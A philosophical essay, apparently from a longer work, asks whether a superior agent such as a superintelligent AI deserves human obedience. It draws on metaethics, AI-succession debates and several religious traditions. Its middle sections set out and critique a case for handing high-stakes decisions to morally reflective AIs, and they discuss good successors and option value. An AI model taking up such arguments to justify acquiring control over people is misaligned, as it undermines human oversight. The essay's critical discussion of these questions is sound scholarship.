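Singer could answer that the villagers' loyalty is just the sort of bias that moral truth ought to correct. The constructivist Sharon Street denies that there is any such independent truth. Her argument starts from the influence of natural selection on human values. Parents who cared for their children left more descendants than parents who did not, and nearly everyone now believes that people have reason to care for their children. A realist has to explain how selection is related to the moral truths, and Street thinks both possible answers are bad:

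- *They are unrelated.* It would then be a remarkable coincidence if selection had pushed our values towards the truth, and we should expect to be badly wrong about what matters.
- *Selection favoured ancestors who grasped the truth.* This is a scientific hypothesis, and it competes with a simpler one. Caring for children helps them survive whether or not it is valuable independently of what anyone thinks.

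Street concludes that value depends on the valuer's standpoint. If so, nothing is valuable in itself, and the superior agent has no knowledge of such value that the villagers lack. It could still understand better than they do what their own values imply, for instance that concern for their grandchildren requires leaving some fields fallow, but its advice would then be based on their values.

The villagers lose just as much. They can no longer say that their love of the valley is correct and the agent's wish for an empty one is mistaken, since each may follow from the standpoint of whoever holds it. But they can still love the valley and defend it.

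Realists can try to use the evolutionary argument against partiality to our own kind. In *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016) ask whether such an argument damages egoism more than universal benevolence. Selection would obviously favour creatures that put themselves and their relatives first, but it is harder to see why it would favour equal concern for distant strangers. If an evolutionary explanation discredits a belief, loyalty to our own kind may therefore be among the first beliefs discredited, and Street's starting point would help Singer against Williams. Street's defenders can reply that people probably arrived at universal benevolence by extending feelings that selection gave them. Selection may explain those feelings, but it less clearly explains the reasoning that extended them.

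Williams had his own grounds for doubting that the agent's goals could give the villagers reasons regardless of what they care about. Grau explains that, for Williams, a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from motives she already has, including her loyalties and projects. Savulescu objects that a father who cared nothing for his children would then have no reason to care for them. Grau answers that imagination and reflection might bring him to care. Derek Parfit took the opposite view. In Walker's interview *Peter Singer — Moral Truths and Moral Secrets*, Singer discusses Parfit's claim that if there are no objective truths about morality, nobody has a reason to do anything. The villagers would then have no reason to resist the agent or to obey it. Grau notes that if Parfit was right that there are such truths, one of them could be that humans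 have reason to care about humanity.

### Why intelligence is no guide to an agent's values

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent machines could destroy humanity, thinks people should expect very little from an agent's intelligence alone. He accepts the orthogonality thesis and adds that no argument could persuade every possible mind, because a mind must be built to respond to that kind of argument. Human values also come from our particular history and have many parts, and losing one part could ruin the rest. A powerful agent that shared all our values except our dislike of boredom might fill the future with one excellent experience, repeated forever.

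Joe Carlsmith calls the underlying attitude "deep atheism", a refusal to trust either nature or mere intelligence to be good. He takes it seriously but asks how far this distrust should extend. If small differences in values become disastrous once a mind is powerful enough to act on them fully, our neighbours' values should worry us too. This complicates the case for standing by "human values", since humans do not share a single set. Some villagers would keep the festivals and others would ban them, and neither group might want the other to have the agent's power. The argument may therefore support keeping power divided more than giving it to humans.

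### The case for putting objective value first

Bentham's Bulldog (2026) defends the opposite view in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought. On this view, humans should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect carefully on morality and change their values when they find good arguments. These AIs should pursue whatever is objectively best, if anything is, and otherwise a reasonable compromise among improved human values.

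The handover would come only after people had strong evidence that the AIs were aligned, coherent and good at philosophy, and after the AIs had done well at smaller tasks, such as running a company. Bentham's Bulldog expects that by then they would be more virtuous than humans, much more intelligent, and fast enough to keep up with very rapid technological change. Humans have a terrible record. Nearly every past society committed what we now regard as atrocities, and it would be suspicious if ours were an exception. Most future minds may be digital, and humans might neglect them as we now neglect the suffering of wild animals.

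The stakes are also very large on this view. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world run on a compromise among moral theories would have less than 10% of the value of the best possible world, and that a world nobody steers by any moral view would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise. The unsteered world would therefore have less than 1% of the value of the best possible world. Someone who believed these guesses would think that loyalty to current human values sacrifices a great deal of value.

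Bentham's Bulldog argues that if AIs discovered moral truths we did not care about, our wants ought to change, because a true moral claim describes something we should care about. Someone about to drink poison has reason to stop even if she does not know it is poison, because she would not want to drink it if she knew. Similarly, we have reason to pursue what we would pursue if we were wiser. If there is no objective value, nothing outranks our wants.

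The poison example is convincing because the drinker already wants to live, and the new fact only shows her how. A villager who reflected until she no longer cared about her valley would be more like someone who had acquired a new taste. A realist can say she was wrong to care so much, but this depends on realism being true, so it cannot support realism.

Bentham's Bulldog also argues that refusing to hand over control would not preserve human values, because they will drift over long periods unless somebody locks them in. Locking them in would be like letting the ancient Egyptians fix the morals of every later society. That is a good reason not to treat present values as sacred. But many people who accept that their grandchildren will think differently also want the change to come through their grandchildren's own arguments, which is one reason to dislike what Williams's aliens propose.

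None of this gives a superior agent a right to obedience. Bentham's Bulldog describes AIs that people have built, tested, and deliberately given power. An agent that arrived in the valley with its own plans would meet none of these conditions.

### Dividing space

The same post proposes a compromise that would give each side most of what it wants. Current human values could govern the solar system and a good share of resources, while AIs used the rest of the universe to produce as much value as possible. Most people care mainly about what happens on and around Earth, whereas an agent trying to maximise value cares about the total, and nearly all the resources are far away. Bostrom's suggestion of sparing one galaxy from conversion into hedonium has the same structure.

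The bargain could fail because people might be horrified by what maximal value turned out to be, as Bentham's Bulldog admits. It could also fail because someone who believed in objective value might object to what humans did with their own share, for instance if it included a great deal of animal suffering. Bentham's Bulldog accepts the risk of serious moral error nearby in exchange for getting things right in most of the universe. The villagers have a more immediate problem, which is that their agent wants the valley too. Dividing land works well when one side wants the valley and the other wants the distant plains.

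### Good successors and the option to wait

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asks which AIs would be good successors, meaning AIs we could be glad to see inherit the universe even if their aims were not ours. He thinks some might qualify, but he also gives an argument for waiting based on *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open. If humans stay in control, they can study the question and hand over power later, but if they hand it over now, they may be unable to take it back.

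Bentham's Bulldog replies that leaving power with humans can be irreversible too, since people have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods and would probably ignore AIs whose moral advice they disliked. This can matter a great deal, as an invented example shows. Suppose an AI has a 70% chance of being a good successor, and the future scores 100 if a good successor takes over, 0 if a bad one does, and 50 if humans keep control. Handing over at once then scores 70 on average.

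Suppose people test the AI first, the test is right 90% of the time, and they hand over control only if the AI passes. There is a 63% chance that it is good and passes, a 3% chance that it is bad and passes, and a 34% chance that it fails and humans stay in charge. The average is 0.63 × 100 + 0.34 × 50 = 80, compared with 70 for handing over immediately. But if people act on a pass only half the time, the average falls to 65, below the 70 they would get without waiting. With these numbers, waiting is better only if they act on more than two-thirds of passes. Christiano's argument is therefore strongest for people who would be willing to hand over control after a pass.

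### Whether a superior agent could matter more

Perhaps the agent's interests count for more than the villagers'. The National Humanities Center's *Enhancing Moral Status?* (2011) says that a being's moral status rises only when others owe it a *kind* of consideration they did not owe it before. If human rights rest on autonomy and practical rationality, and scientists gave some chimpanzees as much of both as adult humans have, those chimpanzees would acquire human rights. It is disputed whether there is a moral status above that of persons.

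Jeff McMahan and Savulescu have both discussed at length the possibility that some beings could have a higher moral status than persons. One argument for it is that status seems to rise with mental capacities from mice to chimpanzees to humans, and the idea that it stops rising at our level is suspiciously convenient for us. According to *Weak transhumanism*, Allen Buchanan argued in 2009 that enhancement could not raise anyone above the status of a person. One reason to agree with him is that personhood may be a threshold. Cleverer humans do not have more rights than others, and beings much cleverer than any human might also have the same status as other persons. Savulescu leans towards treating status as a matter of degree, and accepts that smarter people would then have a stronger right to live. Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, argues that Buchanan's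 response fails, but offers another reply to those who object to enhancement because it might create beings with a higher status than persons.

Higher status for some beings could harm everyone below them. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* notes that adults are allowed to set up political institutions too complicated for children to take part in. Beings capable of much more sophisticated cooperation might then have a right to replace our institutions with ones that shut us out.

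Even so, if the agent's interests counted for more than other people's, nobody would be obliged to serve its goals for that reason alone. A hospital may treat a badly injured patient first because her need is greater, but her need gives her no authority over the nurses. If the agent would suffer terribly unless the valley were empty, its suffering might be a strong reason for the villagers to leave, perhaps a decisive one if its moral status were high enough. That reason would depend on how much the agent stood to lose. A passing wish would not give the villagers such a reason, even if the agent made it an order.

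### Humans in the service of ants

Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* reverses the roles in these cases, making humans the superior agents rather than the weaker party. He wants to know whether people could give useful instructions to an AI as far above them as they are above ants, so he writes short memoirs in the voices of humans whose purpose is to do what ants want, as the ants conceive of it.

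In the first memoir, the humans build bridges and eagerly spear anteaters, but they never develop science, and an unexplained disease destroys the colonies. In the second, they have more freedom and a reward for killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters in enormous farms and release them beside the nests to kill them. Other humans understand infectious disease but may only advise the ants, who cannot follow the advice. In the sixth, humans spread through the galaxy solely to protect ants on Earth, who do not know what a planet is. In the last, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences debates what ants would want if they understood physics, and puts some of them on near-light-speed spaceships.

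Conitzer doubts that any version is completely satisfactory. Human readers will probably also feel that the humans are wasting their lives, and may want to conclude that a superintelligent AI should be free to pursue its own aims. He declines to argue either way. He assumes that the goal is to align AI with humans, and says the analogy may not hold when people use it to decide whether AI ought to serve us.

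The reversal is still a useful check on both sides of the dispute about loyalty. Few people think ants' goals bind us, but it is just as odd to think an ant ought to make way because somebody wants a lawn. We may owe ants some consideration, whether or not they can follow our reasons. The comparison is imperfect, because humans, unlike ants, can ask a superior agent for its reasons and dispute them.

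Conitzer thinks moral realists may feel more comfortable leaving matters to a superintelligence, but he says this assumes they care more about what is right than about their own interests. He asks whether we would be willing to let humanity gradually die out and a society of lizards fill the universe if that turned out to be right.

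## What ethical traditions say about obeying a superior

People everywhere have had to decide what to do when a parent, a ruler or a god demands something that seems wrong. Ethical traditions differ on why a superior deserves obedience, what inferiors may do when the superior errs, and who may judge that it has erred. Members of the same tradition often disagree about these questions too.

### Confucian roles and the duty to remonstrate

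In Confucian ethics, people owe deference because of their roles. A son owes it to his father and a minister to his ruler, even if the son or minister is more intelligent. *How Remonstration Fails* (Sarkissian 2023) discusses Philip J. Ivanhoe's view that the true basis of filial piety, the service and respect that children owe their parents, is gratitude for loving care. Sarkissian finds this sensible as ethics but doubtful as a reading of the classical texts, which rarely make the duty depend on whether the parents are good.

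Deference can include a duty to protest. In the Chinese Text Project's *Filial Piety in Relation to Reproof and Remonstrance*, James Legge's version of chapter 15 of the *Classic of Filial Piety*, a disciple asks Confucius whether a son who simply obeys his father is filial. "What words are these!" Confucius replies. He explains that a king with seven ministers willing to argue with him could keep his kingdom even if he governed badly, and that a father with such a son would not sink into wrongdoing. So a son or minister must remonstrate, or protest to the superior's face, when the superior is about to do wrong. If the villagers stood in this relationship to the agent and thought its plan unjust, they would be failing it by leaving the valley without protesting.

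In *The Analects* 4.18, Confucius says that a son may gently object to what his father does, but that if his father does not listen, he should go back to being deferential and not resent it. According to Sarkissian, most scholars take this to mean that the son must then comply, while a minority think he may hold to his objection and look for other ways to press it. A harsher passage in the *Book of Rites* says that a son must remain respectful even if his parents beat him until he bleeds for admonishing them. According to another passage in the same work, a minister should push back against his ruler and not cover up his faults, but a son should do the opposite with his father.

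Mencius, who lived about a century after Confucius, thought that fathers and sons should not demand goodness of each other, because the demand might fail and estrange them. His model son is the legendary emperor Shun. Shun's family tried to kill him twice, once by setting fire to a building while he was on the roof and once by burying him in a well. He went on loving them, and eventually his father was pleased with him.

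Sarkissian concludes that we should take seriously the complaint of modern critics such as Chen Duxiu and Wu Yu that filial piety makes people servile. Gentle protest may work on parents who are willing to listen, but stubborn parents, who need it most, can ignore it. Likewise, if the villagers could only object to a superior agent and then had to comply, the agent could get anything it wanted just by hearing them out. Remonstrance is more useful with an agent that means well but doesn't know something, such as that a villager is too ill to travel.

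Xunzi, writing in the third century BC, allowed outright disobedience. He endorsed a proverb that Sarkissian quotes in Eric Hutton's translation: "Follow the Way, not your lord. Follow *yi* [what is right], not your father." In the *Xunzi* chapter *Way of the Son* (Chinese Text Project), he says that a filial son disobeys an order if obeying would endanger his parents, disgrace them, or require him to act like a beast. In the first two cases the son is still serving his parents, and only the third depends on the act itself. The chapter also tells how Duke Ai asked Confucius three times whether obedience makes a son filial and a minister loyal. Confucius would not answer, but he told a disciple afterwards that it depends on understanding why one obeys.

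Xunzi did not base the Way on a higher will either. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Xunzi (Hsün Tzu, c. 310—c. 220 B.C.E.)*, he thought the Way is right because it is good for people, not because Heaven approves of it. He also thought Heaven behaves much like nature, neither helping the good nor harming the bad. So farming the valley could not be wrong merely because Heaven, or anyone else, disliked it. But Sarkissian cautions that Xunzi had much less influence on later Confucians than Mencius did.

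### Mencius on tyrants

Mencius was far less patient with bad rulers than with bad fathers. In the Chinese Text Project's *Liang Hui Wang II*, he asks King Xuan of Qi what a man should do about a friend who promised to look after his family but let them go cold and hungry. The king says the man should end the friendship. Mencius then asks about a chief judge who can't control his officers, and the king says he would dismiss him. When Mencius asks what should be done about a kingdom that lacks good government, the king looks around and changes the subject.

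Later the king asks whether a minister may kill his sovereign, as King Wu had killed the tyrant Zhou. Mencius answers that someone who violates benevolence and righteousness is "a mere fellow", so killing Zhou was not killing a sovereign. On this view, a ruler's authority comes from his office, and he loses that office if he abuses it badly enough.

Mencius does not let just anyone decide when that has happened. Ministers from the royal family may replace a ruler who ignores repeated remonstrance about serious faults, while other ministers should leave his service. When King Xuan asks whether to annex the conquered state of Yan, Mencius tells him to do so only if it would please the people there. Mencius treats their contentment as evidence about whether the king ought to rule them, but he does not ask them to decide. Some emperors still found him too dangerous, and the founder of the Ming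 dynasty had passages cut from his book.

Tao (2026), in *Shuwu's Tragedy*, defends Justin Tiwald's view that Mencius was morally criticizing tyranny, not offering an open mechanism for revolt from below. Tao's main evidence is a debate among later Confucians about events in 632 BC. Duke Cheng of Wey had fled his state, and his brother Shuwu governed it well in his absence. When Shuwu planned to return the throne, the duke murdered him. A minister, Yuan Xuan, escaped and accused the duke before the more powerful Duke Wen of Jin, which led to more killings in Wey. The case raises the question of whether punishing a tyrant is more important than restoring order. Villagers who thought of asking one superior agent for help against another would face the same question.

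A Confucian would probably begin by asking what relationship the agent has to the villagers. If it has never raised, taught or governed them, it has no role that entitles it to their deference. It could acquire such a role, but it would then have obligations to them too.

### Islamic theologians on command and reason

Early Islamic theologians argued over their own version of the Euthyphro dilemma. The Mu'tazilites, a rationalist school, held that people can know by reason, without revelation, that some acts, such as injustice, are wrong. They also held that God is just and never commands such acts. The Ash'arites, who followed the tenth-century theologian al-Ash'ari, replied that God's commands and prohibitions make acts right or wrong. Al-Ash'ari argued that doing wrong means overstepping a limit set by somebody above you, and nobody is above God. He accepted that lying would be good if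 God declared it good.

The Mu'tazilites objected to the view that nobody has duties before revelation. Suppose a prophet asks a man to examine the evidence that God sent the prophet. On this view, the man can answer that he has no duty to look until he knows the prophet is genuine, and that he can't know this until he looks. Cudworth similarly argued that a ruler cannot create the duty to obey him by commanding it.

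Al-Ghazali, an eleventh-century Ash'arite, compared the prophet to someone who warns a man that there is a lion behind him and that he will see it if he turns round. Only a fool would refuse to turn round until he knew the warning was true. The man has a good prudential reason to look, but the lion has no authority over him. Al-Ghazali likewise explained obligation largely in terms of the harm that follows from neglecting it, above all in the next life.

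The Ash'arite view does not support obeying any superior agent except God. Al-Ash'ari's argument depends on God having nobody above him, whereas simulators or a distant civilisation would be creatures under God's law like everyone else. Muslims of many schools also accept limits on obedience to human superiors. In a well-known report about Muhammad, a commander told his soldiers to light a fire and walk into it. Some were ready to obey and others refused. Muhammad said that if they had gone in they would never have come out, and that people owe obedience only in what is right.

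The Maturidis, another Sunni school, took a position between the Ash'arites and the Mu'tazilites, and many of them held that reason can recognise some good and evil without revelation.

### Arguing with heaven in Jewish texts

Rachels thought Abraham was stepping out of his role when he bargained with God over Sodom. Genesis can also be read to suggest that God wanted the argument. Beforehand, God decides not to hide his plan from Abraham, because Abraham is going to teach his descendants justice. Abraham then asks, "Shall not the Judge of all the earth do right?" He assumes that God accepts this standard. God agrees each time Abraham lowers the number of righteous people needed to spare the city, though the decision remains God's and Abraham can only object.

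The rabbis in the Talmud's story of the oven of Akhnai go much further. They are arguing about whether an oven made of pieces separated by sand can become ritually impure. Rabbi Eliezer says it cannot, and the majority disagree. He calls on a carob tree to prove him right, and it moves a hundred cubits. Then a stream flows backwards and the walls of the study house begin to lean. The others reply that none of this proves anything about the law. When a heavenly voice declares that the law always agrees with Eliezer, Rabbi Joshua quotes Deuteronomy, "It is not in heaven." Another rabbi explains that God has already given the Torah, which tells judges to follow the majority. The prophet Elijah is later asked how God reacted, and he says that God laughed and said, "My children have defeated me."

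The majority prevail because God has left such decisions to human judges, who may overrule even the best expert on what God meant. Nobody shows that the voice is wrong about the oven, so the story illustrates Estlund's distinction between being correct and being the boss. But the judges' authority comes from a law that God gave them, so the story is less useful to villagers whose agent has never left them anything to decide.

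At the end of the story, the majority excommunicate Eliezer, and his grief brings disasters, including the death of their leader, Rabban Gamaliel. Elsewhere in the Talmud, a heavenly voice says that the law follows the school of Hillel against the school of Shammai, and this time the ruling stands. Medieval commentators had to explain why a heavenly voice was binding in one dispute and not in the other.

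### Surrender in the Bhagavad Gita

The Bhagavad Gita opens on a battlefield, where the warrior Arjuna can't bring himself to fight his relatives and teachers. His charioteer, Krishna, is God in human form, and most of the poem is Krishna's replies to Arjuna's questions. Krishna argues that the soul does not die when the body does, that Arjuna has a warrior's duty to fight, and that people should act without craving the results. Near the end, he tells Arjuna to reflect fully on what he has heard and then do as he wishes. Three verses later, Krishna tells Arjuna to give up all duties and take refuge in Krishna alone. Arjuna answers that his doubts have gone and that he will do as Krishna says.

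Arjuna therefore surrenders after asking for reasons and getting them, and Krishna leaves the final choice to him. But the choice may not be very free, because Krishna has just warned him that if he refuses to fight, his own nature will compel him. Krishna has also shown him a terrifying cosmic form with the enemy's warriors rushing into its mouths, and told him that they are already as good as dead. Pettit would ask whether Arjuna could have refused without fear.

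Arjuna's devotion is a response to more than Krishna's power. In the Gita, Krishna is the source and goal of everything and dwells in the hearts of all beings, so surrendering to him is unlike surrendering to a stranger. Commentators have disagreed for centuries about what Arjuna should surrender. Shankara took "give up all duties" to mean renouncing action for the sake of knowledge. Ramanuja thought Arjuna should keep doing his duties as a form of worship, while giving up his attachment to the results and the idea that he is the real author of his actions.

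Another Hindu school, Mimamsa, bases duty on the commands of the Vedas but holds that the Vedas have no author, human or divine. Its members saw this as an advantage because an author might be mistaken or lying. In their view, no superior agent could create duties by willing them, and people would do better to consult the Vedas.

### Stoic assent

For the Stoics, Zeus is the reason that orders the world, and each person's reason is a fragment of his. Epictetus, who had been a slave, liked to quote a prayer by the earlier Stoic Cleanthes. The speaker asks Zeus and Destiny to lead him and promises to follow willingly, but admits that if he became bad and refused, he would have to follow anyway. A Stoic therefore can't stop Zeus's plan and can choose only whether to go along with it gladly.

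This did not make the Stoics passive. According to Epictetus, Chrysippus said that as long as he didn't know what was coming, he would try to get the things that suit human nature, such as health, because God had made him prefer them. But if he knew he was destined to be ill, he would want to be ill. A Stoic villager would likewise go on farming until she knew Zeus had other plans for the valley.

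For the Stoics, Zeus is perfect reason and cannot err, but rulers can. Epictetus tells how the emperor Vespasian ordered the senator Helvidius Priscus to stay away from the Senate. Helvidius answered that the emperor could expel him, but that as long as he was a member he had to attend and say what he thought right. If Vespasian killed him for it, he would die without trembling. Epictetus also imagined telling a tyrant that the tyrant could chain his leg, but that not even Zeus could overpower his will. An agent with great power and no special wisdom is much more like Vespasian than like Zeus, so a Stoic might submit to what it does without accepting that it has any right to do it.

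### Wiredu on Akan morality

The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu argued that the traditional morality of the Akan, a people of Ghana and Ivory Coast, does not depend on the will of their supreme being, Onyame. Acts are good because they promote human well-being, and Onyame approves of them because they are good. Wiredu pointed out that the Akan had no revealed scripture and no organised worship of Onyame, so they could hardly have learned right and wrong from his commands. They do appeal to lesser spirits, but they abandon a spirit that stops being useful.

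Other scholars have disagreed, including Kofi Asare Opoku, who thought that morality in West Africa generally originates in religion. Fear of spirits and ancestors has given people a motive to behave well. But Wiredu could accept this and still deny that the motive explains why an act is right, just as people who do the right thing for fear of the police do not think that the police made it right.

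On Wiredu's account, people judge a superior's goals by their effects on human beings and need not leave that judgment to the superior. Akan chiefs traditionally governed with a council of elders, and their people could remove a chief who misbehaved. An agent that wanted a village to leave its valley would have to show the villagers how leaving would benefit anyone.

### What surveys find about respect for authority

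Many surveys on this subject use *moral foundations theory*, which proposes that cultures build their moralities from a small set of widely shared intuitions. One of its "foundations" is authority. Atari, Haidt and colleagues, in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), define it as intuitions about deferring to legitimate authorities and defending traditions, which people see as "providing stability and fending off chaos". ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.)

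Atari and colleagues developed a questionnaire about moral foundations, such as authority, with data from 25 populations. Participants rated how well each of 116 statements described them. After testing the statements on 3,360 people in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China, the researchers discarded the weaker ones. Their main comparison covered 3,902 people in 19 populations, and a final study checked the questionnaire against other measures with 1,410 people in three populations. They found that different foundations were influential in different cultures, so authority does not have the same place in everyone's morality.

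The main comparison averaged only about 205 people per population, so a small difference between two countries could easily be due to chance. The participants were also not typical of their countries. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) reports that the researchers warned they had reached only people educated enough to complete an online survey.

Atari and colleagues describe an earlier comparison in which participants from South, East and Southeast Asia were only very slightly more concerned about authority than those from the United States, Britain, Canada and Western Europe. That is a much smaller difference than someone who had read only the *Classic of Filial Piety* might expect. But the participants all answered in English on a Western academic website, so they probably did not represent their regions well.

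It is also hard to tell whether the questions mean the same thing everywhere. A study of 27 countries found that scores on a short version of the older questionnaire were not comparable across them. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* (Doğruyol et al., 2019) tested a short version in 30 societies and found that the theory's five-part structure held up. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a 2026 review, still finds limited evidence that the older questionnaire's structure is valid outside the West. Iranians and Americans, for example, use the scale so differently that a higher average raw score in Iran would not show that Iranians respect authority more.

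People in the same country also differ a good deal. According to UK Values' *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*, conservatives rate authority substantially higher than progressives do, and researchers should stop treating a country as a single culture. Atari and colleagues think the differences within cultures could be larger than those between East and West.

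Even a perfect survey would show only what people believe about authority. If nine villagers in ten thought that everyone ought to obey the strongest agent, their agreement would not explain why the tenth should. The survey questions also concern *legitimate* authorities, whereas the dispute about superior agents is largely about which of them, if any, are legitimate. Because the authority foundation includes defending tradition, the villagers who score highest on it might be the least willing to give up their traditions for a newcomer.

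The surveys were also not designed to measure what people think they should do when an authority errs. A follower of Xunzi and a son who covers up his father's crimes could both say that respecting authority is extremely important. Sarkissian mentions research he did with Emma Buchtel that comes closer to this question. They found that people who are strongly committed to setting aside their own wishes for their parents, and to upholding their parents' prestige, tend to be more passive in the face of corruption. This is useful evidence about how deference may affect people, but we need a moral judgement to conclude that the passivity is bad.

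### If moral truth is relative to a culture

Surveys would matter more if moral relativism were true, because what members of a culture accept would then help determine what is right for them. On one version of relativism, the standards of a person's own culture determine what she ought to do. On this view, the agent's wish that the villagers leave the valley would give them a duty to leave only if their own culture's standards required them to defer to agents like this one.

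Relativism protects the villagers less than it might seem to. If they had always believed that the strong should have whatever they want, they would have a duty to leave. The agent might do nothing wrong by its own standards if it drove them out. It is also unclear which culture is theirs. If the old revere authority and the young do not, a relativist has to say whether the village has one morality or two.

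On another version, a moral claim is true or false relative to the standards of whoever makes it, so the agent and the villagers could both be right about the valley. But the villagers could still ask why the agent's standards should matter to them.

Some people infer from relativism that everyone should respect the values of other cultures. The agent might appeal to this idea to get the villagers to accommodate it, and the villagers might do the same to get the agent to leave them alone. In *Morality* (1972), Bernard Williams pointed out that the inference is confused. If "right" only ever means right for a particular society, it can't follow that a rule of tolerance is right for all of them. Under relativism, a culture has a duty to tolerate others only if its own standards require it.

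An agent from outside every human culture makes the problem worse. Two human societies usually have something to build on, such as trade, marriage or the need to bring up children, but the villagers may share nothing like this with the agent. In *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975), the relativist Gilbert Harman imagined beings from outer space who do not care at all about human life. He thought it would be odd to say that they *ought* not to hurt us, because that would imply that they had some reason to care. We could still judge them to be dreadful enemies and fight them off. By the same reasoning, it would be odd for the beings to tell us that we ought to serve goals we have no reason to care about.

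The villagers and the agent might come to share a morality if they lived side by side for long enough. Harman thought that moralities arise from implicit agreements that reflect the parties' bargaining power. He used this to explain why most people think harming someone is worse than refusing to help. Everyone gains from a rule against harm, but the rich and strong would gain little from a strict duty to help, since they would do most of the helping. An agent that the villagers could not hurt would not need even the rule against harm. It might agree to very little, and whatever the villagers then owed it would depend on terms they had been too weak to refuse.

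## Whether serving a higher purpose gives life meaning

An agent too strong to need a bargain with the villagers might still offer them a purpose. Suppose it says that an empty valley is part of a plan it has pursued for ten thousand years, and that they would help complete the plan by leaving. Some of the villagers might go gladly, because they have wondered what their lives are for and a far greater being has given them an answer.

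Philosophers call the general form of this hope purpose theory. Metz (2000), in *Could God's purpose be the source of life's meaning?*, defines it as the view that a life is meaningful insofar as it fulfils a purpose that God has assigned. If the same were true of other superior agents, it would supply an argument for adopting their goals:

1. Fulfilling a superior agent's purpose makes a life meaningful.
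2. People have reason to make their lives meaningful.
3. Therefore people have reason to adopt a superior agent's goals.

This argument, unlike an appeal to the agent's power or expertise, could give the villagers a reason to want what the agent wants as well as to do what it says.

Metz takes a meaningful life to be one that deserves great esteem for something beyond bare survival. According to purpose theory, a person's life is meaningful only if she fulfils God's purpose for her, and most defenders add that she must do so freely. The theory doesn't imply that God exists, so an atheist could accept it and conclude that every life is meaningless. Metz thinks it could be true even if nobody knew what the purpose was, just as utilitarianism could be true even though it is very hard to tell which act will have the best results. But the argument for adopting a superior agent's goals works only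 if people know those goals. People in a simulation can't adopt its makers' goals if they have no idea why it exists.

Having a purpose is also different from having a meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* lists purpose and significance as separate senses of "meaning". A corkscrew, for example, has a purpose, but nobody thinks this makes its existence significant.

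### Self-surrender and larger causes

People who have found meaning in serving something greater often start from experience rather than theory. Leo Tolstoy writes in *A Confession* that at about fifty he was rich, healthy and famous, but he hid a rope from himself so that he would not hang himself. He could not see why anything he had achieved mattered, since he and everyone who remembered him would die. The peasants around him had much harder lives, but their faith let them meet illness and death calmly. Tolstoy came to think that only faith could connect a finite life with something infinite that death would not destroy.

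The French philosopher Simone Weil wanted to give up much more. In the letters collected in *Waiting for God*, she writes that the most beautiful life would leave no room for choice, and that she would obey God even if obedience somehow led to her damnation. *Gravity and Grace*, a selection from her notebooks, describes existence as something God gives people so that they can give it back. For Weil, people who served God to make their own lives more meaningful would not be giving everything back.

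Weil did not think every powerful being deserved such surrender. She believed God had created the world by restraining his power to make room for other beings, and that people who surrender to him respond to his renunciation with their own. She considered it idolatrous to worship a god who commands wherever he has the power to, so on her view, villagers who surrendered to an agent because it was strong would be committing idolatry.

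Surrender to a higher purpose need not be religious. In the preface to *Man and Superman*, George Bernard Shaw wrote that the true joy in life is "being used for a purpose recognized by yourself as a mighty one". Your own judgment of the purpose matters, because Shaw added that the only real tragedy is being used by selfish people for purposes you recognize as base.

These experiences are good evidence that service can sustain people through great hardship, but much weaker evidence that the cause is worth serving, since people who devoted themselves to murderous causes have felt the same exaltation.

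### Baier's garden party

Kurt Baier thinks purpose theory degrades human beings by treating them as if they were gadgets or slaves whose own aims counted for little. In a passage that Metz quotes, Baier says that we do not disparage a dog by saying it has no purpose. But if a guest at a garden party asks a man in livery "What is your purpose?", she insults him, because she might as well have asked what he is *for*.

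Replying that God's purpose is good for people doesn't answer Baier, who objects to degradation rather than harm. A master who uses a slave for the slave's own good still degrades the slave, and is paternalistic as well. Metz gives a better answer, that God can regard people as useful without regarding them *merely* as useful. He imagines God telling someone that she exists because he would like her to be a moral person, but that her choice would be valuable only if she made it freely, so he must ask her.

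Metz accepts that some ways of promoting a purpose would be disrespectful, such as God threatening people with eternal hell, because no finite wrong deserves infinite punishment. Rewards are easier to defend. It is exploitative to offer a starving woman food in exchange for a kidney, but less clearly so to offer it in exchange for part-time work at a soup kitchen. The motive for creating someone can also matter. A couple who have a child because they want a musician in the family may treat her disrespectfully even if they never push her towards music. Metz thinks that creating someone so that she will act morally need not be disrespectful, if the creator relies on reasons and requests.

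This answers Baier, but it limits how a superior agent can use purpose theory. The agent may explain its plan and ask the villagers to help, but it may not threaten to flood them, exploit their hunger, or declare what their purpose is. If respecting the villagers requires asking them to take on a purpose, they must be able to refuse.

### Food for passing travellers

Even a polite request might be for something trivial or horrible. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick considers the possibility that our role in God's plan is about as important as fixing a mildly annoying leaky tap, or that humans exist to provide food for important travellers passing between galaxies. Being food would not satisfy anyone's longing for a higher purpose, even if the travellers were very important.

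The content of the purpose therefore matters, which leads to a problem like the Euthyphro dilemma. If the agent asks the villagers to help clean a poisoned river, the work is worth doing no matter who wants it done. If it asks them to carry pebbles back and forth across the river, it is hard to see how its wish could make the work meaningful. In both cases the agent's wish seems to add very little.

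A defender can answer that a plan sometimes makes small acts worth more. If a hundred villages each plant a strip of trees where the agent tells them to, they might stop a desert that no village could stop alone. The villagers then have more reason to plant than they would without the plan. But a human engineer's plan could do the same, and the value of the work still comes from stopping the desert.

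It also matters whether the agent needs help. Some critics object that if God's plan depends on human choices, then God needs our help and is not omnipotent. Metz replies that even an omnipotent God could not do what is logically impossible, and that bringing about someone else's *free* moral choice by his own power is commonly held to be logically impossible. A sufficiently capable agent could, however, plant the whole forest itself, so it would not need any work it left for the villagers just to make them feel useful. Their help would be hardest to replace if the agent wanted something that only they could freely give.

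### Metz's dilemma

Metz has his own objection to purpose theory. He takes its traditional defenders to hold that no life could be meaningful without God, so they need to identify something that only God could provide. Several obvious candidates fail:

- *Necessity.* God might prevent our lives from being accidental. But if the universe had always existed and its laws made our existence inevitable, our lives would not be accidental even without God.
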